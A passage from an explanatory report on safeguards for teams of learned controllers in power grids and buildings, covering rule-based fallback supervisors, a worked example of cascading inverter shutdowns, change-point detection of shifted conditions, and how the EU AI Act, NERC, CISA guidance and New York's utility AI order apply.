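CISA advises operators to limit AI systems' active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions. On a feeder with 38 inverters, each acting every three minutes, that person would have to review 760 decisions an hour. Operators could realistically approve bounds on the inverters' actions and handle exceptions, but not approve each action.

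### Fallback to the baseline controller

If a filter can't find a safe action, or an agent loses its sensors, the system needs another controller. CISA recommends that operators set thresholds for returning to non-AI control and plan how to bypass or replace a failed AI system. Fonseca and colleagues include a "Fail-Safe Supervisor" in their design for energy communities. It checks actions before they reach the equipment and can override the agents with a rule-based controller, for example when a car is not charging as expected. These components are located in each house, so they keep working if the internet connection fails.

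Fonseca and colleagues also warn that coordination failures can compound the risks when several agents are in control. A fallback can cause such a failure. Suppose five inverters absorb reactive power on a sunny day, when the voltage would otherwise be 1.070. Each lowers its own voltage by 0.012 and that of each of the others by 0.003, so all five voltages are

1.070 − 0.012 − 4 × 0.003 = 1.046

Each of five inverters has a supervisor that stops its reactive power if the voltage exceeds 1.048. When one inverter's sensor fails, its supervisor stops its reactive power as a precaution. The voltages at the other four inverters then rise to 1.049, so their supervisors stop their reactive power too, and the voltage rises to 1.070 everywhere. One broken sensor has disabled all five inverters, although every supervisor worked as designed. In the Iberian blackout, rising voltage and power plant disconnections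 reinforced each other in a similar loop.

Several changes would prevent this. The inverter with the broken sensor could hold its last setting for a few minutes, then reduce it slowly enough for the others to compensate. The other supervisors could switch to droop control instead of switching off, since droop control absorbs more as voltage rises. Engineers could also test the loss of each agent in turn. Switching off one inverter in a simulator would have exposed the problem.

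Even a well-designed baseline controller is an unfamiliar partner for agents that have never trained with it, like the replacement partners in Tessera and colleagues' simulated game. Training could include episodes in which one or more agents switch to the baseline controller partway through. Without such training, returning the whole team to conventional control may be safer than returning one agent, provided the change is gradual.

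### Detecting changed conditions

A supervisor can respond to a failed sensor immediately, but slow changes, such as a clogging filter, may never cross a fixed threshold. Change-point detection looks for the moment when a stream of data begins to follow a different pattern. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to a team's reward. Their detector has three steps:

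1. It averages the total reward over the last eight episodes, which gives R̄ₑ for episode e.
2. It measures how sharply this average is changing, with Vₑ = β(R̄ₑ − R̄ₑ₋₁)² + (1 − β)Vₑ₋₁ and β = 2/3.
3. It compares the ten latest values of V with earlier ones and raises an alarm if the two distributions differ by more than a threshold.

The comparison uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. With the researchers' settings, the threshold is about 0.92, so the detector raises an alarm only when the latest values are almost completely separate from the earlier ones.

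Saberi Khomami and Vassileva tested the detector on two simulated agents. One saw the colour of a target and sent messages, and the other used the messages to move towards it. Halfway through 40,000 training episodes, the researchers changed either the reward or the colours of the possible targets. They ran each test three times and compared the full method with two simpler versions.

| Detector | Change | Delay in episodes | Alarms before the change | Repeated alarms after detection |
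|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Reward | 251 | 11 | 11 |
| Full method | Colours | 262 | 8 | 10 |
| Averaged reward only | Reward | 104 | 298 | 286 |
| Averaged reward only | Colours | 52 | 300 | 296 |
| Unprocessed reward | Reward | 18,424, in the one run of three that detected it | 0 | 0 |
| Unprocessed reward | Colours | 4,178, in the one run of three that detected it | 0.3 | 0 |

The detector that used only averaged rewards may not have detected the change, though it appears to be the fastest. It raised about 300 alarms in the 20,000 episodes before the change, or one every 67 episodes. At that rate, an alarm is likely within about 100 episodes of any randomly chosen point. The full method raised only about one false alarm every 2,000 episodes, so its delay of about 250 episodes is harder to attribute to chance. Even so, an operator would have received more than 20 alarms in a typical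 run, with no way to tell which one marked the real change.

The delay would also be a problem in a building, where 250 episodes would take about eight months if each were one day of heating. The method monitored agents that were still learning, which is partly why their rewards fluctuate. Agents with fixed policies might produce steadier rewards and fewer false alarms, although normal seasonal changes would also affect their rewards.

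Engineers could get faster warnings from data that arrive at every step, such as the difference between each room's measured temperature and the simulator's prediction. At 15-minute intervals, this gives 96 comparisons per room each day. A lasting difference in one room would also show engineers where to look, unlike a fall in the shared reward. But an alarm that reaches only one agent and triggers its fallback could still unexpectedly change conditions for the others, so the response has to cover all the agents.

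### What laws, standards and audits require

The European Union's AI Act classes some AI in energy supply as high-risk, which places legal duties on its providers and users. Recital 55, *Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* (as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu), covers safety components in the supply of heating and electricity because their failure could endanger people on a large scale. It defines these components as systems used to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure.

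That definition may exclude many learned controllers. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of draft guidelines on the Act, the system must be a safety component used in one of the listed sectors, and its user must be an organisation that authorities have designated a critical entity. Systems that only optimise performance, efficiency or cost are excluded. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

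The examples in *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of the European Commission's AI Act help service, don't make clear whether a team of inverters would be high-risk. An AI system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, which suggests that active control of voltage could be too. A system that optimises the grid by forecasting demand is not high-risk, because other equipment handles the core safety functions. A system that forecasts grid imbalances is also not high-risk, because its link to possible harm is indirect, although the Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability. None of the examples involves several controllers that affect one another. Agents that heat an ordinary office would almost certainly not be high-risk.

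The duties will also apply later than planned. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts. McCann FitzGerald give the original date for critical infrastructure as 2 August 2026. Systems already in use on the new date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030.

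Legal 500 adds that this exemption depends on the type and model of a system. A utility might therefore be able to install more agents of an existing model without losing the exemption. The larger team could have a higher loop gain even though each agent's design would be unchanged.

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with other systems. It does not specify a test for this resilience.

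In North America, NERC's standard PRC-012-2 covers remedial action schemes, which detect predetermined conditions on the transmission grid and respond automatically, for example by disconnecting a generator. At least every five years, planners must evaluate whether each scheme avoids harmful interactions with other schemes and with protection and control systems. A learned controller that adjusts voltage all day would probably not count as such a scheme, and NERC's standards generally do not cover local distribution feeders. But the standard shows that regulators can require this kind of check without specifying how a controller makes its decisions.

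The voluntary 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners lists an "increased risk of cascading failure due to tighter coupling of actions" among the possible effects of unreliable AI. Its recommendations include checks on delays, compatibility and safety, but no test in which several learned controllers act together. According to the guidance, current international technical standards for AI are mostly designed for office computing rather than industrial equipment.

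American states are still finding out where utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list all their uses of AI within 60 days. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, they must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted AI governance frameworks. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) says utilities must file reports twice a year, which the commission will use to decide what further regulation is needed. Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel have asked for a similar inquiry, including details of human oversight for each system, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

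An inventory can show that a utility uses a learned controller, but if it lists systems separately, it does not show which ones act on the same feeder. It may also omit customer-owned equipment, such as home batteries and solar inverters.

| Rule or guidance | Status | Does it test interaction between controllers? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding for high-risk energy systems from December 2027 | A general duty of resilience, with no specified test |
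| NERC PRC-012-2 | Binding on North American transmission grids | Yes, but only for remedial action schemes |
| Joint guidance from CISA and partners | Voluntary | No, although it names cascading failure as a risk |
| New York order | Binding on the state's utilities | No, it requires reports on uses and policies |

### When conventional protection is enough

Many engineers would argue that the risk is small if agents only supervise. An agent that can choose a room temperature between 19 °C and 23 °C cannot overheat a boiler, because the boiler has its own thermostat and safety valve. Local control loops also correct many of the agent's errors, and the existing controls can take over if the agent fails, as they did in the office near Zurich. The European Commission uses similar reasoning when it excludes optimisation systems that leave core safety functions to other equipment.

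This argument is strong for one building but weaker for large groups, because conventional protection mostly protects equipment, not the service it provides. A circuit breaker works correctly when it disconnects an overloaded transformer, but the houses supplied by that transformer lose power. Conventional protection can also spread a failure, as it did when it disconnected power plants in Spain.

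Permitted setpoints can be dangerous in combination. Suppose 10,000 homes have agents with the same policy, and all of them raise their setpoint from 20 °C to 21 °C when the electricity price falls. If this switches on a 3 kW heat pump in each home, demand jumps by 30 MW. The protection in each home would not intervene, because every agent has stayed within its bounds and every thermostat has worked properly.

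Agents can also reduce the margin that protection relies on. Agents that save energy by running a feeder closer to its voltage limit leave less room for an unexpected disturbance, even if they never cross the limit themselves.

Engineers can judge whether the existing protection is enough without predicting what the agents will do. They can assume that all the agents take the most harmful permitted actions at once and may switch actions together at every step. If the building or grid can still provide an acceptable service, errors in the training simulator cannot cause a serious failure through those actions. For 18 rooms with a narrow temperature range, the worst result might be some discomfort and wasted energy. A sudden 30 MW increase in demand from the 10,000 homes might be harmless if they are spread across a national grid, but not if they all depend on one substation with 20 MW to spare.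 The operator would then need to limit the homes' combined demand or how quickly it can change.
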